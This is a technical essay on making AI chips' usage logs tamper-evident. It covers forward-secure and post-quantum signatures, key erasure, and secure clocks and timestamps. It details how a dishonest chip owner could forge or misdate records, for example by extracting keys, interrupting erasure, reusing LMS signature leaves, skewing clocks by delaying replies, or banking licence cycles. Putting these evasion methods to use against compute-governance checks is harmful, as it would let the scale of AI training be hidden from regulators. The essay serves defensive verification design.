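A chip log can use ordinary signatures instead of such specialised schemes, because its hash chain or tree already reduces the records to one head. Cryptographers have also examined ordinary signatures much more closely. At the end of each epoch, the chip creates a new key pair, signs the new public key and the current head with the old private key, and erases the old private key. With a 32-byte public key, an 8-byte epoch number and a 64-byte signature, each handover adds 104 bytes. Changing keys daily for five years adds 190 kilobytes, and an inspector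 would need about a second to check the 1,825 handovers at the rate Crosby and Wallach measured.

### Which keys fit on a chip

This procedure requires storage that keeps a key through a power cut but also lets it be erased on command. A chip without flash has few places to store a key that meet both requirements.

A chip's fuses are the easiest place to store a lasting secret. If the chip computes each epoch's key from the fused secret and the epoch number, it never has to store a changing key, but anyone who reads the fuses can recompute every key, past and future. Hashing the fused secret forward has the same weakness, because the chip would have to go back to that secret after each restart. Similarly, a thief who read the H100's factory-installed secret and knew the firmware's hashes could presumably compute the attestation key for every firmware version the chip had run.

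A chip could instead hold a separate random secret in fuses for each epoch, and destroy each secret by blowing its remaining intact fuses. With 256 fuses per secret, monthly epochs for five years would take 15,360 fuses, about a third as many as an hourly counter. The method works only if a microscope can't distinguish the fuses blown at the factory from those blown later.

Storing the changing key outside the chip doesn't work, even if the chip encrypts it. The owner can copy each encrypted version before the chip replaces it, then decrypt every old signing key if they later extract the encryption key. Flash inside the enclosure would have the same problem if an owner could copy its contents before the chip erased them.

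Keeping the signing key in volatile memory is more promising. At each power-on, the chip generates a random key pair and signs the new public key with a permanent identity key. The new private key signs the session's records and is lost when the power goes off. A thief who later takes the chip apart finds no old session keys, and one who reads the current key can't use it to sign records for later sessions. With a hash chain of keys, by contrast, one stolen key gives the thief all the later ones.

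The identity key remains a weak point. Suppose a chip runs its twelfth session in its first year, and the owner extracts the identity key in the fourth year. The owner can then generate a new key pair, certify it as the key for session 12, and use it to sign false records that show less activity. Both versions of session 12 have valid certificates, and the owner destroys the real one.

This forgery fails if the verifier already has the real session key's certificate or the log head from the end of session 12. The certificate is only about a hundred bytes, and the chip can send it as soon as the session begins. If the chip needs a licence to start work, it can include the certificate in its licence request. The verifier then knows which key belongs to session 12, and nobody can sign new records for that session after the power goes off. The owner can still withhold the session's last records.

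Some sessions last for months, and anyone who steals the session key on the last day could rewrite all of the session's records. The chip should therefore also switch to a new key every day within a session. It needs the identity key only once, at the start of the session, and can then lock the circuit that reads that key until the next restart.

The verifier could also sign each session's public key, and a session would count only after the verifier had signed. A thief with the identity key could then no longer invent past sessions. But the chip couldn't begin a valid session while the verifier was unreachable, and the owner would need protection against a verifier who refused to sign or denied having signed.

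### Erasing a key

Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can delete its old keys irretrievably. Dörre and Ottenhues assume the same, and describe secure erasure as a research topic of its own because it is hard to achieve.

Static RAM (SRAM), the fast memory on the chip itself, is the natural place for a session key. After the power fails, its data usually fades within about a second at room temperature but can last for minutes at very low temperatures. A memory cell that holds the same bit for years also ages unevenly and may tend to power up showing that bit. The chip can counter this by regularly inverting the stored key or moving it to other cells.

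Flash memory, by contrast, can hold a key for years. It erases data only in large blocks, so the controller often writes a new value elsewhere and leaves the old one in place until it clears the whole block. Wear levelling, which spreads writes evenly across the memory, can leave several old keys behind. Even erased cells may keep a little charge. A chip that stores keys in flash therefore needs direct control over erasure and should confirm that the block is blank before using the next key.

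A key may also leave copies in the processor's registers, the signing engine and temporary buffers. The chip has to clear each copy, but compilers sometimes remove code that overwrites a value the program never reads again. It is easier to keep the key inside one hardware block that signs on request and never releases the key.

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, calls erasure "zeroization" and sets stricter rules at higher levels. At level 1, the operator may carry it out by procedure, for instance by destroying the module. This doesn't help a verifier, because the operator is the chip's owner, the party being checked. At levels 2 and 3, the module itself must overwrite unprotected secrets and signal when it has finished. Overwriting one unprotected secret with another doesn't count, so a chip that writes K₄ over K₃ fails the rule. It should compute K₄ somewhere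 else and then clear K₃. At level 4, the wipe must be immediate and uninterruptible.

The owner controls the chip's power supply and could use it to interrupt the erasure of a key, which is a serious threat. In recent years, researchers have read secrets from on-chip memory by keeping its supply voltage up while the rest of the chip restarted. Others have lowered a chip's voltage so abruptly that its clock stopped, along with the circuits that should have wiped the secrets, but its memory kept its contents. Such an attack lets a thief take a key before the chip can erase it.

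A chip can't rely on noticing such an attack in time, so it should reduce what the attack can reveal. It can wipe its key memory at every start before any other code runs, and keep a small charge store inside the protected enclosure to complete a wipe. Frequent handovers help most, because they remove old keys while the chip is working normally. With daily handovers, a thief who freezes the chip gets the current day's session key. The identity key is more valuable, so it should stay out of ordinary memory except briefly at startup, when the chip uses it.

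### False records with genuine signatures

Forward security protects every record the chip has already signed, including false ones. If a tampered counter under-reports an hour's work, the chip signs the wrong figure with that day's key and erases the key that night, after which the false figure is as well protected as a true one. An honest owner who finds a faulty sensor can't amend the old record, so the chip has to report the correction in a new record.

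Changing keys also can't help if the owner extracts the identity key before the chip writes its first record. The owner can then certify every session, and the verifier would see correctly numbered epochs and valid signatures throughout.

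## Signatures that must last for decades

Suppose a chip signs its hourly records in 2028, and in 2045 one treaty partner accuses another of having hidden a training run in 2028. The evidence is 17-year-old signatures. If the chip used ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme whose signatures fit the example's 64-byte field, those signatures are reliable evidence only if nobody can compute the chip's private key from its public key. A large quantum computer could do that. Cooper, Apon and colleagues (2020) warn in *Recommendation for Stateful Hash-Based Signature Schemes*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that such a machine would break every scheme in the main federal signature standard of the time.

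Erasing old private keys protects a log against thieves, but not against a quantum computer, which could work out the erased keys from the public keys that stay in the log. An owner with such a computer could then sign a harmless-looking version of the 2028 log. The owner could also dismiss a genuine record as a forgery by the accuser, who might have a quantum computer too.

Kao's security proof helps to show which part of the log would fail. A forger's chance of passing off a record that the chip never signed is at most

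k × (chance of finding a hash collision) + (chance of forging a signature)

where k is the number of fields in a record. Cryptographers expect hash functions to withstand quantum computers, so the records would still fit together under their log head. But nothing would prove that the chip had produced that head.

The problem affects chips that companies are buying now. Petrie and Aarne expect that AI development after 2030 may still run on hardware from data centres built between 2025 and 2030. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft from November 2024, would disallow ECDSA in federal systems after 2035. A chip installed in 2030 would be finishing its five-year log that year.

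### A key that signs once

Hash-based signatures need no mathematics beyond a hash function. Their building block is a one-time signature, a key pair that can safely sign a single message. The common version, the Winternitz scheme, signs the message's hash digit by digit. Cooper and colleagues illustrate it with a short hash of eight hexadecimal digits, 63F1E90B, in which the letters A to F stand for 10 to 15:

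1. The signer picks a random secret for each digit and hashes it 15 times in a row. The ends of these chains form the public key.
2. To sign, the signer reveals the value that lies as many steps along each chain as the digit indicates, so 6 steps for the 6, 3 for the 3 and 15 for the F.
3. The verifier hashes each value the remaining number of times (9, 12 and 0 for those digits) and compares the results with the public key.

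A forger can hash a revealed value forward but not backward, so they could turn the 6 into a 7. To stop this, the signer also signs a checksum, which is the sum of 15 minus each digit. Here it is 9 + 12 + 0 + 14 + 1 + 6 + 15 + 4 = 61, or 3D in hexadecimal. Raising any digit of the hash lowers the checksum, so at least one checksum digit must fall, and the forger would have to run that digit's chain backward.

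### One public key for a million leaves

A chip needs thousands of one-time keys, and the verifier shouldn't have to store them all. So the signer hashes each one-time public key into a leaf and combines the leaves in a Merkle tree, as a log does with records. The root is the long-term public key, and each signature includes the hashes needed to compute the root from its leaf.

NIST has approved two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, and both have detailed specifications. *Leighton-Micali Hash-Based Signatures* (McGrew, Curcio and Fluhrer, 2019), published as RFC 8554, specifies LMS. XMSS, specified a year earlier in RFC 8391, works in much the same way, but McGrew and colleagues estimate that LMS is about four times faster.

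To keep signatures short, an LMS signer can treat each byte of the hash as one digit with 256 possible values. That takes 34 chains, and a signature from a tree of height *h* comes to 1,136 + 32*h* bytes. The choice of height matters for the running example:

- Height 15 gives 32,768 leaves and signatures of 1,616 bytes. An hourly log would use up the leaves after three years and nine months.
- Height 20 gives 1,048,576 leaves and signatures of 1,776 bytes, so all 43,800 records fit with plenty to spare.

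LMS has no height in between, although XMSS offers height 16, which gives 65,536 leaves.

The larger tree takes longer to generate at the factory, because the signer has to compute every leaf before it can compute the root. Each leaf takes 8,671 hashes, so a tree of height 20 takes 9.1 billion. McGrew and colleagues needed three minutes for this on a 3.3-gigahertz Xeon processor, compared with six seconds for height 15. A chip that computes a million hashes a second would need two and a half hours. Verifying a signature takes the Xeon about 1.3 milliseconds, so it could check a chip's 43,800 signatures in a minute.

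### When a leaf signs twice

In a simplified example, the hash has two hexadecimal digits, which need two checksum digits. A chip uses leaf 505 to sign a record with hash A2, then reuses it for a record with hash 3C. Each hash or checksum digit gives the position of the revealed value along its chain.

| | Hash digits | Checksum digits |
|---|---|---|
| Record with hash A2 | 10, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Record with hash 3C | 3, 12 | 0, 15 |
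| Earliest values the owner now holds | 3, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Values needed for a false record with hash 75 | 7, 5 | 1, 2 |

The owner can't sign any other hash with only one of these signatures. An owner who has both can take the earlier value on each chain and hash it forward to the values for 75. The same method works for 158 of the 254 hashes that the chip didn't sign.

A real hash has many more digits, so a false record will rarely fit at the first attempt. But an LMS signer mixes a random value into the hash and includes that value in the signature, so a forger can keep trying new random values without changing the false record. Cooper and colleagues warn that two signatures from the same leaf make forgeries computationally feasible.

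This makes rollback much more damaging. In the earlier example, the owner restored the chip's state from record 504 and hid 168 records, but the chip still wrote every later record. If the rollback also resets an LMS chip's leaf number, the chip signs new records with leaves it has already used. The owner can then use the old and new signed records to write false records for those leaves without the chip.

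The leaf number should therefore be kept in protected state, using fuses, paired flash or outside machines, as with any other counter. Cooper and colleagues require the signer to store the next leaf number before it releases a signature, so that a crash can't make it reuse a number. They also permit signing only inside hardware with strong physical protection, and forbid exporting private keys even in encrypted form.

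The key is easy to store because an LMS signer can derive every leaf's secrets from one fixed 32-byte seed, which can be kept in fuses. As with any fused secret, a thief who reads the seed can also derive the old keys.

McGrew and colleagues recommend using two levels of trees to reduce both problems. A permanent tree signs the root of a second tree, which exists only in volatile memory and signs the records. The chip makes a new second tree at each start, much like the session keys described earlier, so it advances its permanent leaf number once per start instead of once per record. It loses the session's secrets when the power goes off. A permanent tree of height 10 is enough for 1,024 starts.

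Reusing a leaf at the top level would be worse, because an owner with two signatures from the same permanent leaf could certify their own tree and fabricate a whole session.

### Leaf numbers as sequence numbers

Every LMS signature contains its leaf number, which the owner can't change because the verifier uses it in each hash on the way to the root. If the factory uses leaf 0 for a test, record 501 uses leaf 501. If the log contains leaves 502 and 504 but not 503, a signature is missing.

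The record's own sequence number would also show this gap, but the leaf number counts everything the key has ever signed. In an earlier example, the owner cut the power, discarded a busy record 505 and got the chip to sign a nearly idle one with the same sequence number. An LMS chip that advances its leaf number before releasing a signature would sign the replacement with leaf 506, and the missing leaf 505 would reveal the swap. Leaf numbers can't reveal missing records at the end of a log, since no later leaf follows them.

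Some gaps in the sequence of used leaves are harmless. A chip can reserve leaves in blocks to reduce wear on its memory. Suppose it reserves leaves 505 to 528, stores 529 as its next starting point, and loses power after signing with leaf 510. When it restarts, it skips leaves 511 to 528, which it never used.

A dishonest owner could produce the same gap by letting the chip sign through leaf 528, then cutting the power and destroying the last 18 records. At top speed, those records cover 64.8 units of work. Doing this once on each of 100,000 chips would hide 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about two-thirds of the AI Act's threshold.

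The verifier can close this loophole by having the chip count the whole block of 24 hours toward the total when it reserves the leaves. The total is then high enough whether or not the missing leaves signed anything. For an hourly log, storing the leaf number every time is simpler, since a TPM's memory outlasts five years of hourly writes. A crash then wastes at most one leaf. Cooper and colleagues also mention that a rare internal glitch could make a signer skip a number, so the verifier should ask about a single missing leaf rather than make an accusation.

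### Counting the bytes

NIST has also approved quantum-resistant schemes that don't require the signer to keep track of past signatures. They are ML-DSA, which relies on hard problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions (Federal Register, 2024). SLH-DSA has so many keys that the signer can pick one at random with little risk of harmful reuse. The IETF's *SLH-DSA Signature Algorithm in CMS* (2024) calls it "much less fragile" for this reason.

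Its signatures are large, however. According to NIST slides, even the smallest takes up 7,856 bytes and requires 2.2 million hash calls, or about 0.2 seconds on a 3.1-gigahertz server processor. Here are the totals for one chip over five years:

| Scheme | Bytes per signature | One signature an hour | One signature a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA | 64 | 2.8 MB | 0.1 MB |
| LMS | 1,776 hourly, 1,616 daily | 77.8 MB | 2.9 MB |
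| ML-DSA, smallest version | 2,420 | 106 MB | 4.4 MB |
| XMSS, height 16 | 2,692 | 118 MB | 4.9 MB |
| ML-DSA, largest version | 4,627 | 203 MB | 8.4 MB |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | 7,856 | 344 MB | 14.3 MB |

Hourly LMS signatures take up nearly nine times as much space as the original 8.76-megabyte log. For 100,000 chips they come to 7.8 terabytes, which is cheap to store but awkward to send out of a data centre that limits its outside connections.

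*Additional Parameter Sets for HSS/LMS Hash-Based Signatures* (Fluhrer and Dang, 2025) defines smaller LMS signatures that use 24-byte hashes, which would reduce the hourly total to about 50 megabytes. Cooper and colleagues caution that with hashes this short, a signer with enormous computing power might find two messages with the same hash after about 2⁹⁶ attempts. Even if 100,000 chips in an AI data centre each made 10 billion attempts a second, the search would take 2.5 million years, and the owner would also need the chip's signing key.

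Signing only a daily Merkle head saves far more (see the last column of the table). The IETF draft *SLH-DSA-MTL-DNSSEC* (2026) uses the same idea to authenticate a growing series of messages in the internet's naming system with SLH-DSA.

A power cut can still leave the newest records unsigned. The chip can avoid this by updating the head in protected memory every hour and signing it when power returns. If the head is only in volatile memory, the owner can rewrite up to 23 records, though counting usage in advance would protect the total. Reusing a leaf also does more harm, because one forged head covers 24 records instead of one.

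### Renewing old evidence

A chip that can sign only with ECDSA can still leave lasting evidence if someone timestamps its signatures before anyone can forge them. For example, a verifier could send a hash of an old log head and its signature in 2033 to a timestamp authority, a service that signs hashes together with the current time. If the authority signs with a quantum-resistant scheme, the verifier can prove in 2045 that the ECDSA signature already existed in 2033, when presumably nobody could forge one.

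*Evidence Record Syntax* (RFC 4998; Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) sets out a standard format for records whose timestamps can be renewed. When a timestamp's signature scheme starts to look weak, the archivist gets a new timestamp that covers the old one. When the hash function starts to look weak, the archivist has to hash all the original data again with a stronger function, because the old hashes no longer tie the data to the timestamp.

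Renewing signatures takes very little computation and storage. One timestamp can cover a Merkle tree over the final heads of 100,000 chips, with at most 544 bytes of hashes per chip. Replacing the hash function requires reading all 876 gigabytes of hourly records, which takes about 15 minutes at a gigabyte a second. The detailed kernel lists would take much longer because they total 1.6 terabytes per chip, though a server with eight chips could process its own lists in under four hours.

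It is hard to know when to renew a signature. A late renewal is worthless because the ECDSA signature might already be a forgery, and a government that builds the first large quantum computer may keep it secret, even if that government is a party to the treaty. The verifier should therefore renew early and from its own copies, since an owner with something to hide may deliberately let the deadline pass.

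### Standards and chips in late 2026

US federal agencies can use LMS, XMSS, ML-DSA, SLH-DSA, or older signature schemes such as ECDSA. NIST also intends to standardise a scheme based on FALCON, whose smaller version has signatures of about 666 bytes. *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, April 2026) proposes six more versions of SLH-DSA.

NIST's *Call for comments* (2026) explains that these versions have smaller signatures because each key can sign at most 2²⁴ times (about 16.8 million). An hourly log needs only 43,800 signatures in five years, but a chip that signed ten kernel entries a second would reach the limit in less than three weeks.

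The rules for LMS and XMSS are also changing. *Update on SP 800-208* (Moody, 2024) announced that NIST would revise its recommendation so that private keys can be exported, after complaints from industry. Companies that sign firmware want backups in case a signing device fails. *Hash-Based Signatures* (Wiggers, Bashiri and colleagues, September 2026) gives guidance on managing leaf numbers and backups. A usage log doesn't need exported keys, since a dead chip does no work that needs recording and its old signatures remain valid. The verifier should therefore insist on the original ban on exporting keys.

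Roots of trust in chips have so far adopted quantum-resistant schemes mainly to check signatures rather than make them. OpenTitan can check its startup firmware with SLH-DSA, and Caliptra can check firmware with LMS. Neither feature is enough to sign a log with LMS, because signing requires a leaf counter and checking doesn't.

Caliptra 2.0 can also sign with the largest version of ML-DSA. If a chip that included Caliptra signed its log head this way every day, the signatures would take up 8.4 megabytes over five years, and there would be no leaves to reuse. But ML-DSA signatures have no leaf numbers, so the verifier would have to rely on the chip's own counters to detect a second version of a record.

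## Secure clocks and external proof of time

Each record in the example log has an 8-byte time field, and the chip signs whatever its clock shows. If the owner can set that clock, the log can give the wrong date for the work even if its signatures are valid, its totals match and its hash links are unbroken.

Suppose a rule against large unlicensed training runs takes effect on 1 January 2029. An owner who trains a model that January gains by backdating the work to December. If the rule gives each owner a yearly quota, one who has used up the 2029 quota by November gains by postdating December's work to 2030.

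An owner can also benefit from changing the clock's speed. If the chip's clock runs 10% slow, a 30-day licence lasts 33 days and each logged hour holds 67 minutes of work. The running total still includes all of that work, so a logged hour at top speed would show 4.0 units, more than the 3.6 the chip can do in a real hour. The owner would have to keep the load below 90% to avoid an impossible record. A fast clock spreads the work over more logged hours, so a chip training at full speed looks lightly loaded.

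### Order, elapsed time and date

A verifier would need separate evidence to establish that record 503 came after record 502, that an hour passed between them, and that the chip signed record 503 at 3 a.m. on 14 March 2029.

| Claim | Evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Hash links and sequence numbers | Whether a minute or a year passed between two records |
| Elapsed time | A steady counter that the owner can't adjust | When the count began, and how long the chip was off |
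| Calendar date | Messages to and from someone outside the owner's control | What happened between the messages |

Hash links put records in order only within one chip's log. To show that a record on chip B came after one on chip A, B has to include A's log head in its own record.

### The chip's own clock

A clock counts the ticks of an oscillator, usually a quartz crystal that vibrates at a nearly constant rate. An ordinary crystal may be wrong by 50 parts per million, which is 4.3 seconds a day or about 26 minutes a year. That is accurate enough for hourly records. But the crystal usually sits on the circuit board, where the owner can replace it with a slower one or feed the chip an artificial signal. The chip can compare the crystal with an oscillator built from its own transistors, but that oscillator's speed varies by several percent with temperature and voltage, so the comparison detects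 only large changes.

A chip also stops counting when it loses power. Many computers have a small battery-powered clock for this reason, but the owner can disconnect the battery. After a restart, the chip has no record of the date or how long it was off.

The TPM, the security component in most servers, has a clock that handles some of these problems. It can sign a time report with five values, which Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime(1)*, a manual page, describes:

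- *Time* is the number of milliseconds since the TPM last started.
- *Clock* is the number of milliseconds that the TPM has been powered on. Arch Linux's *tpm2_readclock(1)* adds that this count starts from the last Clear command, which resets the TPM for a new owner.
- *Reset count* is the number of resets since that command.
- *Restart count* covers lesser events, such as shutdown commands, since the last reset.
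- *Safe* is a yes-or-no flag. "Yes" means that the TPM has never reported a higher clock value than the present one.

None of the five is a calendar date. The clock value survives a power cut because the TPM saves it to permanent memory, but only at intervals. If the power fails when the clock has reached 1,000,000 seconds and the TPM last saved it at 999,000, the clock repeats those 1,000 seconds after the restart. The TPM reference code in Android's source repository therefore sets the safe flag to "no" after any disorderly shutdown. A verifier should read the clock value together with the reset count, because the same clock value can appear before and after a power cut.

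The reference code also refuses to set the clock to an earlier value, as another file in Android's repository shows. The owner can still set it forward, or return it to zero with the Clear command. A verifier who wrote down the clock value at the last inspection can detect a large forward jump, because the clock will have advanced by more time than has passed. The Clear command also restarts the reset count, and the clock will usually show less than it did before.

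The clock's speed is a bigger problem. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar et al., 2025) reports that an attacker who misconfigures a TPM can make its clock drift by up to 32.5% from real time. The table compares this with the drift of an ordinary crystal.

| Time since the last outside check | Error of a 50-ppm crystal | Error of a misconfigured TPM |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4.3 seconds | 7.8 hours |
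| 30 days | 2.2 minutes | 9.8 days |
| One year | 26 minutes | 119 days |

A chip that keeps a usage log does not need to let its owner adjust the clock's speed, so its firmware should not include a command for doing so.

### A limit on each side

Outside evidence can limit how far someone could falsify a record's date in either direction. The chip includes a newly published random number in the record before signing it. Nobody could have known the number earlier, so the chip must have signed the record after publication. The owner then deposits an anchor, a copy of the log head, with someone outside the owner's control, whose dated receipt proves that the record existed by that date.

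Suppose the chip signs record 502 at 02:00 and includes a random number published at 01:59. It works for an hour, then signs record 503 at 03:00 with a number published at 02:59. An outside service receives the new log head at 03:10.

The chip therefore signed record 503 between 02:59 and 03:10. The 02:59 number doesn't show when the work in the record began, because the work came before the signature. But the chip started that work after signing record 502, so the work took place between 01:59 and 03:10. An hour of work in that 71-minute window can be misdated by at most 11 minutes.

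In general, if the number appeared at time a and the deposit arrived at time b, then

a < time of signing < b

and any claimed time between a and b can be wrong by at most b − a. This gap is the room left for backdating, and for postdating too.

The owner relays both messages and can widen the gap by giving the chip an old random number or by delaying the deposit. To evade the rule that starts on 1 January 2029, an owner could deposit one head on 1 December and the next on 1 February, and keep 5,800 chips switched off throughout December. In January, the owner would start the chips with a false date of 5 December, feed them random numbers published in December, and train at top speed for 20 days. The run would use about 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act's threshold. The verifier could tell only that the work took place between 1 December and 1 February, so the claimed dates would pass.

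With daily deposits, this fails because the anchor for 25 December doesn't cover records that claim to be from that day or earlier. The owner could still move work done on 1 January into 31 December. One day's work at top speed on all 100,000 chips is 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little under the threshold. With hourly deposits, the most the owner could move falls to 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

A verifier can assume that the work took place at whichever end of the gap is worse for the owner. For a rule that starts on 1 January, for example, it dates each record by the first anchor that covers it. An owner then gains nothing by delaying a deposit, and an honest owner whose network fails for a few days has a reason to find another way to send the head.

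### Services that receive a hash

In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a service for timestamping documents that would not have to be fully trusted. Seyedkazemi Ardebili credits them with the idea of linking timestamps through hashes. If a service signs only a document's hash and the current time, a bribed operator can sign an old date instead. Linking adds data from the previous customer's certificate to each new one, so to backdate a document, the operator would have to fit it between two certificates that other customers already hold. Surety, a company that grew out of this work, began printing a hash in *The New York Times* every week in 1995, so anyone changing its earlier records would also have to change libraries' copies of the newspaper.

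The most common standard for timestamp authorities is RFC 3161, an internet specification from 2001. The authority receives only a hash of the document, so it never sees the contents, and it adds a serial number to each signed token. Software publishers already use such services to date their signatures, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system for AI agents uses one too.

The verifier has to trust the authority's clock, its key and its honesty, because the standard doesn't require linked certificates. Two treaty partners could each run an authority and have both authorities sign every site head, so that each partner can rely on the token from its own authority. An authority's signature also ages, so long-lived evidence needs the same renewal as other old signatures.

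A timestamp proves that a document existed by a certain date, but not that it didn't exist earlier. Oprea and Bowers point out in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage* that timestamps prevent backdating but not forward-dating, because a user can get a later timestamp for the same document. In their solution, a company's server commits to all of its archived documents at the end of each period. It arranges the documents' hashes in a tree, where each hash determines its own position, and deposits the 32-byte root with a trusted party. To prove that a document wasn't in the archive in March, the server shows that its position in the March tree is empty.

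This works in their setting because every document reaches the server before the company archives it. But a chip owner could keep a record out of the March tree and add it in April. The March tree would then prove only that the owner hadn't deposited the record that month, though the chip may well have signed it in March. A random number inside the record is better evidence of when the chip signed, since the owner can't insert a newer one afterward.

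Petrie and Aarne suggest that publishing a hash in a public blockchain could replace an auditor's statement that the hash existed by a certain time. The verifier then trusts that nobody can redo the computing work behind the later blocks. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, but the machine that creates a block sets its timestamp, and other machines accept timestamps up to two hours ahead of their own clocks. These timestamps are precise enough for a daily anchor, and one transaction a day containing the site head could cover all 100,000 chips.

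### Beacons and Roughtime

A randomness beacon publishes a new random value at regular intervals. NIST started one in 2013, and the current version publishes 512 bits every minute, signed and linked to earlier values. Its users have to trust NIST not to reveal a value early, which is a problem if the owner under inspection is a US company and the verifier is a foreign government. In drand, a network that several organisations launched in 2019, nobody can compute the next value unless a set number of members cooperate.

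A chip can hash together values from both beacons and put the result in its record. If at least one value was secret until publication, the record can't have been made before that value was published. The verifier should archive the values with their publication times, since a beacon may close during a chip's five years of service.

Roughtime can supply both limits. The protocol aims to tell the time securely to devices that don't know it, and to give them a format for reporting inconsistencies between time servers (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026, *Roughtime*). The device sends a nonce, and the server signs a reply that covers the nonce, the current time and a margin of error. The device then derives its next nonce from that reply and sends it to a different server, which fixes the order of the replies. If the second server's time is earlier than the first's by more than their margins allow, the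 two signed replies prove that at least one server was wrong.

A chip can use a hash of its log head as the nonce in a request to a time server. The server's signed reply proves that the head existed at the stated time. If the chip includes a hash of the reply in its next record, this also proves that the chip signed that record after the stated time. One exchange an hour would date the whole log, provided the verifier trusts at least some of the servers.

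The Internet Engineering Steering Group approved Roughtime as an experimental standard on 17 March 2026, according to the IESG's *Document Action* (2026), and by the end of that month it was in the publisher's queue. A note forwarding the announcement to another mailing list describes Roughtime as "already widely deployed" by cloud and content-delivery companies. Posts on the *proto-roughtime* Google Groups forum suggest more modest use. One participant asked in January for an up-to-date list of servers, and the operator of one server announced in April that it supported the latest draft. A verifier who needs five years of service would do better to run several servers than to rely on volunteers.

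### A host that holds back messages

The owner's server carries every message between the chip and an outside clock, so it can delay a signed reply even though it can't forge one. Researchers have studied this problem for programs in Intel's SGX enclaves. SGX once had a trusted-time function, but programs haven't been able to use it since 2020, and *COoL-TEE* (2025) notes that readings from other time sources pass through the untrusted operating system.

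Network clocks usually correct themselves with four times. The device notes when it sends a request (T₁), the server notes when it receives the request and when it replies (T₂ and T₃), and the device notes when the reply arrives (T₄). The device then calculates its error:

θ = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

The formula assumes that the request and the reply take equally long. Suppose the device's clock is exactly right and messages normally arrive almost instantly, but the owner holds the reply for two hours. T₄ is then 7,200 seconds later than the other three times, so the formula gives −3,600 seconds and the device sets its clock back by an hour. Delaying the request instead would set the clock forward.

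The chip can limit this attack by discarding any reply that takes more than two seconds, which keeps the error to at most one second. Even if its own counter runs a third slow, the error is at most about a second and a half. The owner can still block every reply, in which case the chip should mark its records as undated.

Setting a clock's speed is harder. In *Triad* (2023), enclaves on three servers in a local network keep a shared clock and query an outside time authority when all of them have been interrupted. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, rebuilt the system from its published description and attacked it.

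Each Triad enclave measures its processor's tick rate by asking the authority to reply either immediately or after one second, then comparing the number of ticks during the two waits. The messages are encrypted, but the host can guess which is which from the timing. When the researchers delayed only the one-second replies, by 100 milliseconds, the enclave counted 1.1 seconds' worth of ticks as one second, so its clock lost 91 milliseconds every second. A chip with this clock would fall 33 days behind in a year. When the researchers delayed only the immediate replies, the clock gained 113 milliseconds every second.

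A fast clock also affected the other servers. When a Triad enclave resumes after an interruption, it requests the time from the others and adopts any time later than its own, so two uncompromised servers jumped forward to match the compromised one. An owner who controlled a single chip in such a cluster could postdate the records of all the others.

TriHaRd is a redesign of Triad by Bettinger and others, including two of the same researchers. Enclaves measure how fast their clocks run over longer periods, such as 100 seconds, and use each other's clocks only as a check. An enclave can't give the time until enough others agree with its clock, and it must repeat the check after every interruption or after 1.5 seconds without one. In a test with one compromised server out of three, the slowed clock stayed within 130 microseconds of the correct time, whereas Triad's lost 93 milliseconds every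 second. The attack also left the compromised server unable to give the time for 40% of the test.

These results depend on most of the servers being honest, and an AI company owns every server in its data centre. TriHaRd also assumes that an attacker wants the time service to keep working. A chip owner might be happy for it to stop if the chip kept computing without dates. The other clocks in such a scheme would have to belong to outsiders, as with the outside counters that protect against rollback.

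T3E, another scheme for SGX, gets its time from a TPM and limits how many times a program can use each timestamp. If the host delays new timestamps, the program slows down, and its customer may notice. With a usage log, the owner who delays the timestamps is also the customer who would notice the slowdown.

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect whole virtual machines, show that hardware can protect the tick counter directly. If the host shifts the counter on a TDX machine, the processor reports an error when the machine resumes. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a steady count that the host can't alter. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes a weaker arrangement on RISC-V, an open processor design, where any firmware with the highest privileges can set the time register. In an AI chip, only the root of trust should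 be able to write to the clock.

### Data centres with no outside connection

An isolated data centre can receive random numbers without sending anything out. A day of NIST's values is 92 kilobytes, which a storage device or one-way link can easily carry. The chip can't check whether a value is fresh, but an old one only widens the gap that the verifier already counts against the owner. Satellite time is weaker evidence because a transmitter in the building can imitate ordinary GPS signals.

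The anchor has to be sent the other way, from the site to the outside. A site head is 32 bytes, or 64 characters in hexadecimal, so someone could read it over the telephone once a day. If the owner won't allow even that, a resident inspector or a witness can sign the head on site and keep a copy.

When a monthly inspection is the only contact with a chip, inspectors have to rely on the chip's own clock to date records made between visits. Suppose they visit on 1 March and 31 March, and each time they give the chip a nonce and collect its log head. If the chip ran without interruption between the visits, they can use its clock count to date every record from that period to within a few minutes.

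If the chip counted only 20 days of a 30-day period, it was apparently off for the other 10, and the verifier doesn't know when. A record that the chip signed after 12 days of running could come from any time between day 12 and day 22, and the owner can choose the most convenient date in that range.

A TPM that runs 32.5% slow counts 20.25 days between the two visits, the same reading as if the chip had been off for almost 10 days. A chip that was really off must have restarted, so if the reset count hasn't changed, the clock was slow. An owner could restart the chip once to make a slow clock look like a shutdown, so the verifier might also want the building's electricity records.

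### Saving up unused time

Some designs limit use by counting clock cycles instead of relying on dates. In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, a chip needs regular licences and measures how long each one lasts with a secure real-time clock or a cycle counter. They warn that with a cycle counter, the owner could secretly leave the chip idle and save the licensed time for later.

Suppose a regulator issues each chip a monthly licence for 30 days' worth of cycles, and unused cycles stay valid. An owner leaves 10,000 chips idle from January to March and collects three licences for each. If the regulator stops issuing licences in April, the owner can still run every chip at top speed for 90 days, a total of 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is nearly eight times the AI Act's threshold. FlexHEG licences also set the oldest firmware version a chip may run, so the owner could do all of this work under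 the old rules.

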